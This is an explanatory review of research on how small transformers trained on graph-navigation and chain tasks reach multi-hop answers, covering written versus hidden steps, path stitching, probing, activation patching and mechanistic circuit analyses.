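# Whether small transformers trained on multi-step chains write out the intermediate steps or jump to the answer

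## Following a chain through a graph, and the ways a transformer can reach its end

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Many questions people ask these models take several steps to answer, each depending on the one before. To find out how a transformer gets to the answer, researchers train small ones from scratch on an artificial version of the problem, in which the model has to name the node that a walk through a graph reaches. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) uses this graph navigation as a stand-in for multi-step reasoning in general. Researchers disagree about whether the network goes through every intermediate node in order, in its output or internally, or reaches the right node some other way.

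A directed graph is a set of nodes with one-way edges between them. For example, a graph might have five nodes and four edges: A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. Each move along an edge is a hop, and the sequence A, B, C, D, E is a chain. Walking from A to the end of the chain at E takes four hops, so the chain depth is four.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary language models and mostly node names in graph experiments. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The number of layers, called the network depth, is independent of the chain depth, so a transformer with two layers may have to follow a chain of four hops.

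Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as reading from the vector at one token and writing to the vector at another. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The new vector at each position is the old vector plus the outputs of both parts. These intermediate vectors are among the network's activations. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

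Attention is well suited to single hops. Suppose the input lists the edge "A B" and the current token is A. One head copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position now records that A came before it. A head in a later layer matches the current A to that record and copies B forward. Elhage and colleagues found this two-head circuit in small models and named the second head an induction head. It develops only in models with at least two attention layers. Four hops are harder because the network must find each node before it can look up the next. One pass has only as many sequential stages as the model has layers, so theorists expect limits on direct answers to questions that need many hops.

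### What the training data look like

Experimenters can put the graph in either of two places. With the graph in the prompt, the edges appear in the input and change from question to question. With the graph in the weights, the edges stay fixed, the model learns them during training, and the input names only the nodes in question. For the walk from A, the training strings might look like this:

| | With written steps | With a direct answer |
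|---|---|---|
| Graph in the prompt | C D, A B, D E, B C; start A: B C D E | C D, A B, D E, B C; start A: E |
| Graph in the weights | start A: B C D E | start A: E |

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) train on both arrangements and name the goal node as well as the start. The difference between the arrangements is large even in big models. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, all three answered at least 94% of questions correctly up to three hops. When they had to recall the facts from memory, accuracy was already down to 37–64% at two hops, although they could recall each fact individually. Even with the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy was only 29% at six hops, and the other two fell to chance.

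Training consists of next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a string and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next. During training that beginning is always correct, whatever the model itself would have output, and this is called teacher forcing. For the string with written steps, training maximises

log P(B | question) + log P(C | question, B) + log P(D | question, B, C) + log P(E | question, B, C, D).

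Each term asks for one hop. The direct-answer string has a single term, log P(E | question), and that one term spans all four.

After training, the model is no longer given the correct preceding tokens. It generates one token at a time and each output becomes part of its next input, so an early error can lead to more errors later. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) puts the chance of a fully correct response at roughly (1 − ε)^L, where ε is the error rate per token and L is the number of tokens. With a 1% error rate, a four-token chain is fully correct about 96% of the time, and a 200-token response about 13% of the time.

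Their main worry is instead about a failure that arises during training. They built graphs in which several equally long paths leave one start node, and the model must write the path to a named goal. After the first node, each token is one lookup away from the token before it. Teacher forcing supplies that earlier token, so the model can fit most of the answer without planning. Only the first node requires finding out which path leads to the goal, and once the model fits the other tokens by lookup, they no longer provide a training signal for learning how to do this. With d paths, models that had reached perfect accuracy on up to 200,000 training examples chose the right path on new graphs about 1/d of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When the task was to write the same paths backwards from the goal, even models trained from scratch learned it. The walk from A has no fork, so it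 avoids this problem, but many of the graphs in the literature do have forks.

### Four ways to reach E

The model may write B, C and D before E. Each of these written steps requires one lookup from the token just output.

It may instead output only E and compute B, C and D as hidden steps, with one layer finding B, a later layer using B to find C, and so on. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) sets a task of this sort. Several branches leave a source node, the prompt names a goal at the end of one branch, and the model must output only the first node of that branch. To find that node, the model must trace the branch back from the goal one edge at a time.

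Parallel composition also leaves no written trace, but it joins different parts of the chain at the same time. An early layer joins A–B with B–C to get "A leads to C", and C–D with D–E to get "C leads to E". A later layer joins those two results to get "A leads to E". The distance covered can double with each round of joining, so four hops can take two rounds and eight can take three. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) gives a small example of joining, in which a trained transformer merges the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7) before it picks node 5 as the next step.

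Finally, the model may guess from a statistical cue, a feature of the question that predicts the answer without the model following the chain. In the running example, E is the only node that never comes first in an edge, so a model that had learned to output the dead end would be right every time. Adding a second chain, F to G to H to I to J, creates a second dead end, so the same rule is right only half the time. *ImplicitHop* includes decoys for this reason, and *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* uses extra branches. With b branches, a blind guess is right 1/b of the time, and memorising answers doesn't help because the test graphs never appear in training.

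A correct E alone could come from hidden steps, parallel composition or a lucky cue. A correct written chain doesn't settle how the model got its answer either, since the model might have reached E without relying on the nodes it wrote. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) checks for this by replacing the chain with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template. If the model still outputs E, it can do without the chain's content on those inputs.

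Papers on this topic often use the word "shortcut", but they mean quite different things by it. It can mean a valid shorter path. If the graph also had an edge from B to D, then A, B, D, E would be a legitimate route, and Khona and colleagues find that their models favour such routes. Dai and colleagues use "shortcut edges" for moves that the graph does not contain, such as A to C. In work on automata, a shortcut is a parallel algorithm that needs fewer layers than the problem has steps. Elsewhere it is a statistical cue. Bachmann and Nagarajan extend the word to the lookup that teacher forcing makes possible, and in *Ceiling of a Task* a shortcut exists whenever the model can answer, by any means, without its chain. A finding that "transformers learn shortcuts" may therefore be praise or criticism, so the word appears below only with its meaning stated.

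### What "every step in order" requires

A written chain goes through every step in order if it is complete, correctly ordered and made only of real edges. For the walk from A, the output B, C, D, E meets all three conditions. The output B, D, E skips a step and also contains a false edge, because no edge runs from B to D. The output C, B, D, E includes every node but in the wrong order, so it also contains false edges. If the graph has only one route, a chain that begins at the start, finishes at the answer and uses only real edges must also be complete and in order. This does not hold if there are several routes. For example, if an edge did run from B to D, the output B, D, E would be missing C only if the task required C.

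Experimenters therefore use more than one measure. Khona and colleagues separate missteps, which are false edges, from planning failures, in which the path ends somewhere other than the goal. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) uses models of about 0.8 million parameters and draws 8,000 paths from the graph to measure both the probability of invalid tokens and how well the model covers the possible paths. Coverage would be poor for a model that avoided invalid tokens by repeating one safe path.

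When a prompt supplies the graph, only the edges it lists should count as valid. Dai and colleagues built prompts from 225,808 subgraphs of one ten-node graph. Early in training, their model often wrote edges that belonged to the full graph but were absent from the prompt. Such edges are consistent with the full graph learned in the model's weights, but they are errors for the subgraph in the question.

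### Looking for hidden steps

Checking written steps is easy. Hidden steps need instruments, and two do most of the work.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property. For the walk from A, they would record the vector at the last position after each layer while the model answers E directly, and train probes to predict B, C and D from it. If the probes could predict B from an earlier layer than C, and C from an earlier layer than D, that would be consistent with the model following the chain in order. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) uses probes after every layer to study chains of 20 hops in a transformer that runs its vectors through the same layers several times.

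A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses, not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe separately, and later layers may ignore the information it decodes. A failed probe is weak evidence of absence, since the information may be in a form the probe cannot decode. When the graph is stored in the weights, the same C always lies two hops beyond a given A, so a flexible probe could learn that pairing itself from a vector that encodes only A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends simple probes and a control with random labels. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels is probably memorising.

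Activation patching intervenes in the computation by saving a model's activations on one input, using them to overwrite chosen activations during a run on a second input, and measuring how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). With the two chains above, one could save an activation from the question that starts at F, paste it into the run on the question that starts at A, and check whether the answer changes from E to J. If it does, that activation carries information that later layers use.

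The activation could carry the intermediate node H or already carry the answer J. Giving the two prompts different edges beyond H would distinguish the two cases. If the activation carries H, the model should output the node H leads to in the second prompt, whereas if it carries the answer, the model should still output J.

Patching gives causal evidence, but only for the prompts tested. Pasting activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while pasting corrupted activations into a working run tests whether the original ones are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when two components can each perform the same function, corrupting only one changes nothing, so a component with a backup may appear unused.

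Patching one component at a time also reveals little about how components interact. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider candidate explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less in the components' outputs. For components with idealised linear connections, single patches cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that class when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. The problem may be smaller in practice. In a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Still, separate patches at B, C and D do not establish that B feeds C and C feeds D, because that is a claim about interaction.

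### Why the models are small

Large language models learn from text that no one has read in full, so a correct answer to a four-hop question may have appeared in the training data. In a graph experiment, the researchers generate every training string. They know which edges, paths and pairs of nodes the training data contains, and can hold back the ones they want to test. They can also use a program to check each step against the graph, without having to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

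A small network is also easier to analyze. Khona and colleagues use two layers for most experiments, then reduce the model to one layer with a single attention head and reproduce its accuracy with a short calculation on its vectors. No one can do that for a model like GPT-3, which has 96 layers, and findings from a two-layer model may not hold in one that large. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues expected their findings to remain at least partly relevant to much larger models, but judged that a full account of those models was a long way off.

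## The view that small transformers write out each step

Suppose the training data contain every edge on the walk from A to E through B, C and D, but no string with both A and E in it. A model that has to go straight from A to E has no example to draw on. If it can write B, C and D first, each token it predicts is one hop from the token before it, and the training data cover all of those hops. This locality argument is the best reason to expect small transformers to write out the steps.

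### The argument from local data

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, turned this argument into a theorem and an experiment. Their nodes are random variables and their edges are direct influences of one variable on another, which makes the network a Bayes net. A question gives the value of one variable and asks how likely another is to have a certain value. Their example is the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both.

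The experimenters compare three ways of getting an answer from the same trained model. In direct prediction, the model gives a probability for the target variable immediately after the observed one. In scaffolded generation, the experimenters choose the best intermediate variables and their order, and the model fills in a value for each before the target. In free generation, the model also generates the variable names, and continues until it outputs the target's name. Because the intermediate values are random, the experimenters repeat the last two procedures several times and average the results.

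The theorem concerns variables in a single chain, with training data that contain only neighbouring pairs. The learner minimises

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q),

where q is the learner's distribution, p is the distribution of the training data and u is the uniform distribution. The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second pulls the learner towards uniform guessing. The theorem states that, for any two variables that are not neighbours, the average scaffolded estimate is closer to the true probability than the direct one.

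The proof starts with neighbours, to which both terms of the loss apply. The learner's best estimate for them is a weighted average of the true conditional probability, with weight λ, and the uniform probability 1/n, with weight 1 − λ, where n is the number of possible values. Non-neighbours never occur together, so only the second term applies to them and the learner's best direct estimate is 1/n.

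Chaining the neighbouring estimates together also gives a mixture of the true probability P and 1/n, and the weight Λ on P is the product of the weights of the individual links. The scaffolded estimate therefore misses P by (1 − Λ)|P − 1/n|, while the direct estimate misses it by |P − 1/n|. Since Λ lies between 0 and 1, the scaffolded estimate is closer unless P equals 1/n, in which case both are exact.

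This proof assumes that a uniform distribution stays uniform as it passes along a link. Prystawski and colleagues note that they could relax this assumption if the learner, roughly like their transformers, fell back on the target's overall frequency instead of a uniform guess.

The theorem is about the loss and the data, so it does not determine what a transformer will do. The learner in the proof can pick any distribution, so its estimate for an unseen pair need not depend on its estimates for the pairs it has seen. In a real network, these estimates might be linked. For example, the network could combine A–B and B–C internally and answer correctly at once. The theorem shows that the training loss does not encourage this.

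### How much the steps help in a simple chain

Suppose each variable in a chain is 0 or 1 with equal probability and agrees with its neighbour 90% of the time. The probability that neighbours agree is then 0.4 above one half. Each further hop multiplies that deviation by 0.8, the difference between the chances of agreeing and disagreeing (0.9 − 0.1), so after k hops it is 0.5 × 0.8^k.

If a learner shrinks every link's deviation by a tenth, chaining its estimates gives a deviation of 0.5 × 0.72^k. Direct prediction gives a deviation of zero for any pair that is not adjacent.

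| Hops | True probability of agreement | Estimate with steps | Direct estimate | Squared error with steps | Squared error of direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.759 | 0.500 | 0.0037 | 0.1024 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.500 | 0.0050 | 0.0419 |

At two hops the direct estimate's squared error is about 28 times as large, and at four hops about 8 times. The advantage shrinks because the learner's small errors build up along the chain and because the true probability drifts towards one half, which makes a blind guess less wrong. Prystawski and colleagues therefore chose networks with strong dependencies for their experiment. The probability doesn't drift in a graph where each node has a single successor, because E follows from A with certainty however many hops lie between them.

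### What transformers did with local data

They generated 100 random Bayes nets, each with 100 two-valued variables and 100 edges. In each net, they picked 25 strongly related pairs of non-adjacent variables and ensured that no training sample contained both members of a pair. They kept the ten nets whose pairs were most strongly related, drew a million samples from each, and trained a separate transformer from scratch on each set. The transformers had ten layers and about 33 million parameters.

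A local sample consists of one randomly chosen variable and its neighbours out to a random distance, in shuffled order. Each variable has a one-in-five chance of being left out. The sample begins with the name of its last variable, marked as the target.

After this training, both scaffolded and free generation came significantly closer than direct prediction to the true probabilities for the held-out pairs. Writing the same number of irrelevant variables first didn't help, so extra tokens alone cannot explain the gain. The models could answer directly, but only about variables that had appeared together in the local samples. For strongly related pairs of this kind, direct prediction was nearly perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004.

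Changing the training data removed the benefit. When samples showed nearly all the variables at once, free generation was not substantially better than direct prediction. In another condition, the samples grouped variables by the neighbourhoods of a different network, so variables that appeared together often had little influence on each other. Those models had not learned reliable single steps to chain together, and their estimates were close to the target's overall frequency.

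Models trained on local data with written steps also needed less training. Free generation reached its best accuracy after about 200 million tokens. Direct prediction took about 650 million tokens to match that accuracy, even with complete samples that included the pairs in question.

But the gain depended on averaging over several traces. The experimenters drew ten per question, and with only one or two, random variation in the intermediate values made written steps less accurate than direct prediction. This loss of accuracy doesn't occur in a graph where each node has one successor.

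More importantly, the models did not always write out every relevant step. About 70% of the freely generated traces from locally trained models fully separated the two variables, meaning that the written variables blocked every route by which one could influence the other. The remaining 30% did not, yet free generation was about as accurate overall as scaffolded generation, which always used a complete set. Many traces were also long, and their length had little relation to their accuracy. So the models benefited from relevant steps, but they did not need all of them or have to leave out irrelevant ones. Omissions matter more in graph paths, where leaving out a required node usually creates a false edge.

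The results were nearly the same for a three-layer model, a five-layer model with 4.5 million parameters and a twelve-layer model with 87 million. Only a model with 8,644 parameters failed to learn the distribution at all.

Experiments on much larger models fit the same pattern. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, on pairs of invented facts. The model completely failed to combine two facts learned from separate documents without writing out the steps. It had some success when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether transformers could directly answer a very simple two-hop question about birth years after general training on a trillion tokens. Only those with eight billion parameters reached about 50% accuracy, and 500 tokens of background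 text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

### Stitching paths together

Khona and colleagues found a similar benefit in graph navigation, where the model had stored the graph in its weights. They used two kinds of acyclic graph, each with 200 nodes. In a Bernoulli graph, the nodes have a fixed order and each possible forward edge exists with probability 0.05. In a hierarchical graph, the nodes form ten layers of 20, and edges run only from one layer to the next, again with probability 0.05. Nodes tend to be further apart in the hierarchical graph because no edge can skip a layer.

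They trained one two-layer transformer on strings that included the intermediate steps and another on strings with only the start and the goal. Both models had to finish with a token for "path" or "no path". The training data included every edge as a path of length one, so a missing edge could not explain either model's failures. The data also included all the paths between 20% of the connected pairs of nodes, and an equal number of unconnected pairs.

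On new pairs, the model that wrote steps was more accurate for both graphs, and the difference was larger for the hierarchical one. It remained more accurate when the experimenters replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens with random ones. The advantage shrank when they added edges to the hierarchical graph.

They then limited the length of the training paths in the hierarchical graph and tested the models on pairs of nodes at least as far apart as the limit. The written steps helped more when the training paths were shorter. They attribute this to stitching, in which a model that has trained on A, B, C and on C, D, E can write A, B, C, D, E, although it never saw the whole path. This is the locality argument applied to paths instead of probabilities. However, a lower limit also leaves fewer pairs of nodes from which to draw training paths, which complicates the comparison.

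A correct "path" token doesn't guarantee a correct path, so they also tracked errors in the written nodes. False edges declined first, and the model began to get much better at finishing at the goal only from around the 200th training step. This order makes sense because avoiding a false edge requires knowing only which nodes follow the current one, whereas choosing among several real edges requires information about the goal. In some other setups, false edges become more common as training continues.

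### How the model picks the next node

To see how the model made that choice, Khona and colleagues reduced it to a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward network. The head attended mostly to the goal and the current node. This suggested a short calculation:

score(next) = e(next) · (v(goal) + v(current)).

Here e(next) is the vector for a candidate node, and v(goal) and v(current) are the vectors that the attention head reads from the goal and the current node. The calculation outputs the node with the highest score, makes it the current node, and repeats.

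The v(current) term in the score can favour nodes with an edge from the current one, and the v(goal) term tends to be higher for nodes closer to the goal. On 500 new pairs of nodes, this calculation was 99.8% accurate and the full one-layer model was 99.6% accurate. Across 2,000 pairs, the two produced the same path more than 75% of the time.

The model writes the path one hop at a time, but it doesn't search ahead. Training stores an approximate distance from each node to each goal in the vectors, and the model moves to a neighbour that appears closer to the goal. About 20 numbers per node were enough to handle all the held-out pairs in a 200-node graph.

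The same mechanism explains why the models tend to take short paths. In the Bernoulli graph, their paths were shorter on average than the actual paths between the same nodes. Khona and colleagues call this a simplicity bias and warn that, in reasoning, it could mean leaving out important steps.

However, a shorter path may be a valid shorter route through the graph rather than a path with skipped steps. The length comparison uses only averages and does not check whether each edge exists. Elsewhere in the same work, a path counts as correct only if all its edges exist and it ends at the goal. If the 99.6% figure uses that standard, nearly all the one-layer model's paths were valid, including the short ones. The evidence therefore points more to a preference for short routes than to missing nodes, although it does not test this directly for the paths in the length comparison.

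The rule for choosing tokens could also affect the comparison. Suppose the route from B through C is longer than the route through D, and a model has correctly learned to go to D 60% of the time and to C 40% of the time. If the experimenters always take its most likely token, it will always go to D, and its average path will be too short even though its probabilities are right. Khona and colleagues do not state which rule they used for this comparison, but the link between distance and score suggests that at least part of the preference comes from the model itself.

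In a separate test, they asked for a path between the same two nodes 3,000 times at each of several temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. Low temperatures produced few different paths, most of them correct, while high temperatures produced more variety but also more errors. Intermediate temperatures produced the largest number of different correct paths.

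### Where stitching fails

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, found almost the same calculation and a serious limit on it. They gave transformers a start and a goal in a graph of 100 to 500 nodes and had them write the path. In a simplified one-layer model, the score for each possible next node is the sum of two learned entries. One depends on the current node and records the edges, and the other depends on the goal and records which nodes can reach it.

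The edge entries are easy to learn. The goal entries are incomplete, because the model learns that a node can reach a goal only when some training path to that goal passes through the node after its start. Suppose the training paths include A → B → C and C → D → E, and the model must find a path from A to E. B has a high edge score but no goal score, because no training path to E went through B. D has a high goal score but no edge from A. The model might choose either, and choosing D creates a false edge from A to D.

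Next-token training doesn't fix this. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each next node followed a given current node and goal in training. Whenever E is the goal and the next node is not B, training lowers the entry linking E to B. Learning that B also leads to E would move the model's probabilities away from the training frequencies and raise the loss.

Wang and colleagues grouped their test questions by how many segments of training paths the model had to join. Accuracy was high when the start, or a node one hop from it, had appeared on a training path to the goal. It was much lower in most cases when the model had to join more segments, and six-layer models had the same difficulty. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) addresses this problem by training models to predict several tokens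 at once and changing their architecture.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the main experiments by Khona and colleagues, the training data included all the paths between a fifth of the connected pairs of nodes, so a new question probably often began near a node that training had already linked to the goal. Their test with short training paths measured how much written steps improved the "path" or "no path" answer, and that answer can improve even if the model still gets many long paths wrong.

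Writing out the steps makes each hop local, but which hop to take can still depend on a distant goal. Free generation in a Bayes net largely avoids this difficulty because the model can keep writing variables until it reaches the target, and unneeded ones do little harm.

### Joining whole subgraphs

Khona and colleagues also tested a more deliberate kind of recombination. The model learned ten subgraphs of 100 nodes each in training. The prompt gave example paths that crossed from one subgraph to another, and the model had to use these connections to write a path through several subgraphs. The researchers kept ten of the 45 possible pairings of subgraphs out of training.

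The model could follow new orders of subgraphs, including ones in which neighbouring subgraphs had never been consecutive in training. When the prompt offered two chains to the same goal, the model tended to follow whichever came first. It could pass through up to four intermediate subgraphs, the most in any training example, and failed beyond that. This kind of limit often appears in work on length generalization.

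### Learning many long paths from a few short ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari report a more optimistic result about length in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They ask how many training paths a model needs if each next token depends only on the last few tokens. They call a path covered once all its edges have appeared in training, even if the whole path has not.

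Their first theorem applies to any directed graph without cycles. If the training paths are a uniform random sample, the expected number needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most |E|/ε, where |E| is the number of edges. The bound holds because a rare edge takes a long time to turn up, but few paths need it. If an edge lies on a share s of all paths, t random paths miss it with probability (1 − s)^t, and missing it leaves at most a share s of the paths uncovered. Summing s(1 − s)^t over all t gives 1, whatever s is, so the edges contribute |E| in total. Dividing this total by ε gives the bound, by Markov's inequality, a standard limit on how often a quantity can be large.

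A graph with 20 layers of three nodes, and an edge from every node to every node in the next layer, has 171 edges and almost 3.5 billion complete paths. By the theorem, 3,420 random paths are enough on average to cover 95% of the complete paths.

The other two theorems are about de Bruijn graphs, in which each node is a string of the last c tokens and each move adds a new token and drops the oldest. With V possible tokens, the graphs in these theorems have at most V^c(V + 1)/2 edges, while the number of paths grows at least exponentially with V. Paths of at most 2c + 1 moves are enough to cover every edge, because it takes at most c moves to get from a start to the edge, one to cross it, and at most c more to reach an answer. The longest path can be much longer. For example, with c = 2, 40 tokens, 26 start nodes and 40 answer nodes, paths of at most five moves can cover every edge in a graph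 whose longest path has at least 46 moves.

A model might fail to use the coverage its training data provides, so Nadgir and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch on such graphs. They counted a path as learned if the model gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have under uniform sampling. The number of training paths needed to learn 95% of all paths was about 7.1 × |E|^1.01, where |E| is the number of edges, so it grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of edges. For some graphs, the training data contained only about one in 10^11 of the possible paths.

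The transformers also learned paths much longer than any in their training data, and the difference grew with the size of the graph. But they needed longer training paths than the theorem's minimum, which depends only on c. The length they needed grew in proportion to the longest path in the graph.

These models handled lengths beyond those in training, but the models joining subgraphs did not. One likely reason is that the last c tokens contain everything the first group needs for the next move, however long the path already is. A model joining subgraphs has to find the right connection among the examples in a prompt that grows with the chain. The two groups also encoded token positions differently, which could matter for longer strings.

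Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether the repeated edges have to be visible in the tokens. They cut each path into blocks of 4, 8 or 16 tokens and relabelled the tokens by a fixed rule that differed from block to block. The relabelling preserves the original path, but the same edge looks different in different blocks. The number of training paths needed rose with the number of edges in the relabelled graph. The models were learning the moves between relabelled tokens and did not recover the simpler original graph.

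### Steps have to carry the intermediate result

The same group fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations. For 3x + 4 = 19, an operation would be "subtract 4 from both sides", and the state after it would be the new equation, 3x = 15. In graph terms, the operation is a move and the state is the node it leads to. All the models that wrote out their reasoning listed the operations, but they differed in how often they wrote the state.

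A model that wrote the state after every operation got 97.3% of the answers right. One that listed only the operations got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a model that answered directly. Accuracy with frequent states was almost the same when the experimenters reduced the number of examples to equalise the number of training tokens, so extra training text did not explain the difference. When the model wrote the state after each operation, accuracy stayed mostly stable on problems with up to 12 operations, the longest in training, and fell on longer ones.

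These models relied on what they wrote. When the experimenters replaced the correct next state with one from a different problem, the model trained to write frequent states tended to continue from the new equation and ignore the earlier reasoning. When no state was replaced, it never reached a correct answer through incorrect operations, whereas 16.6% of correct answers from the model that wrote no states followed incorrect operations.

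A drawback of relying on written states is that one mistake can affect every later step. Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one. The random operation applied to both sides of the equation, so the solution stayed the same, but the model had to undo it. When each operation had a 20% chance of replacement, the model that wrote states frequently gave 333 correct answers, and the model that wrote none gave 473. At 30%, the numbers were 190 and 428. The researchers recommend writing states at a moderate rate to balance accuracy and robustness.

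They found a similar benefit from written states in questions about stories that required tracking who believed what. Writing out the current beliefs after every event gave an accuracy of 0.866. Restating each event and its immediate effect took nearly as many tokens but gave only 0.438. As in the Bayes nets, a short trace with just the relevant steps could do better than a longer list. Here, a trace of only the key sentences reached 0.694 with a median of 38 tokens.

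Larger models may depend on recent steps too. Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, when it could attend only to the prompt and its last 70 tokens. It solved none of the problems when 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens replaced the last 70.

### Whether the models only copy a format

These models write their answers in steps because their training strings contain steps. Khona and colleagues trained separate models with and without written steps, and the data determined which kind of answer each model gave. Copying explains the content of the answers less easily, because the models wrote correct paths between pairs of nodes that were absent from training, and the transformers trained on de Bruijn graphs had seen only a tiny fraction of the paths they learned.

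Free generation is a better test because the models were not trained on worked solutions to the test questions. The training samples were shuffled lists of nearby variables, and none included both variables in a held-out pair. The models still tended to write variables that connected the two. When models were trained in the same format but on the wrong neighbourhoods, only 34% of their traces fully separated the pair, compared with 70% after training on the right ones. The choice of steps must therefore have come from the local relationships in the data.

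This answers only part of the objection. Every training sample names its target at the top and gives the target's value last, so the models saw many examples of other variables being written first. For direct prediction, the experimenters put the target's name immediately after the observed variable. Prystawski and colleagues show that written steps help and that a model can select useful ones, but not that it would write steps if the format allowed it to answer at once, as reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can.

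## The view that the steps are carried out inside the network

A model that outputs E straight after the question may still have computed B, C and D internally, one layer after another. On this view, a direct answer and a written chain can follow the same steps and differ only in where the intermediate nodes appear.

Since correct answers alone can't confirm this, the evidence comes from researchers who took trained models apart, and they found more than one mechanism.

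### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in binary trees, in which each node has at most two children. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree, then gives a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node with no children). The model writes the whole path from the root to the goal, so this isn't a direct answer in the strict sense. But wherever the path forks, the model has only one pass through its layers to work out which child leads to the goal before it writes the next node.

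The model has one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

The model works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path from A to E is A–B–C–D–E, in a tree with side branches, and the model has to choose the node after A. The first layer copies the source of each edge to the position of its target, so the position for E in the edge D–E also holds D. The same layer copies the goal, E, to the last position in the prompt. In the second layer, the head at that last position attends to the edge that ends at E and copies D. The third layer does the same for D and copies C, and the fourth copies B, the child of A that the model should write next. Because the first layer only prepares the edges, a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 of them, which is five for this model.

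Linear probes support the first stage. A probe trained to recover both ends of an edge from the position of its target had an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00, the maximum, after it.

There is causal evidence for the climb itself. Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching that tests a specific hypothesis about what a component contributes. If the head in the third layer writes the node two edges above the goal, and nothing else that matters, its output on one tree should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree with the same node in that position. They swapped outputs this way for the heads in each layer, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. The swaps would have lowered performance if a head had also carried other information that later layers needed. The test therefore links each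 layer to a particular node, which a successful probe can't do.

For paths longer than five edges, the model also climbs from other nodes, using positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as those of commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. In a chain that runs from A to I in eight hops, the last position has climbed from I through H and G to F after four layers. If a comma's position started from F, it has meanwhile climbed through E and D to C. Both positions now hold F, so a later layer can copy the comma's segment to the last position, which then moves from F to C in one step.

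To test whether the model uses these segments, the researchers replaced the register activations after the fourth layer with activations from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. But the segments didn't account for all of the model's success on long paths. The model's last two layers also favour children of the current node that are not leaves. This statistical cue avoids most dead ends without tracing a path to the goal, and it works well here because long paths in 16-node trees have few side branches.

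The same small model therefore follows hidden steps in order when it has enough layers, joins segments when it doesn't, and partly guesses on the hardest cases. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the edges were shuffled in training. In preliminary checks, other orders seemed to produce similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

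### Joining segments in parallel

For Brinkmann's model, parallel composition is a backup. A model could also rely on it entirely. On the eight-hop chain from A to I, it would proceed like this:

| After layer | Segments available | Nodes at which the layer joined them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F, F–G, G–H, H–I | none |
| 2 | A–C, C–E, E–G, G–I | B, D, F, H |
| 3 | A–E, E–I | C, G |
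| 4 | A–I | E |

The model needs only four layers for eight hops, whereas a model that covers one hop per layer would need nine. Every edge contributes to the answer, so the model hasn't skipped any of them. But it doesn't follow the nodes in order, since it uses H two layers before E, although E comes before H on the chain.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a mechanism close to this. They trained six-layer transformers to output the next node on a path from a start to a goal in a graph of up to 41 nodes. In the trained models, the position for each node holds a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer adds the set of another node that is already in it. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap much, the set roughly doubles. This model searches from every node at once, whether or not the question needs it, whereas Brinkmann's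 model climbs mainly from the goal and uses a few other nodes as backups.

To find the mechanism, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time to see which ones affected the answer, then changed the input to see what information those weights depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges led to the output from every node on the path. Almost all the examples they checked in the trained models met this criterion, and an untrained model showed no such pattern. They acknowledge that the models might also use other heuristics alongside the merges.

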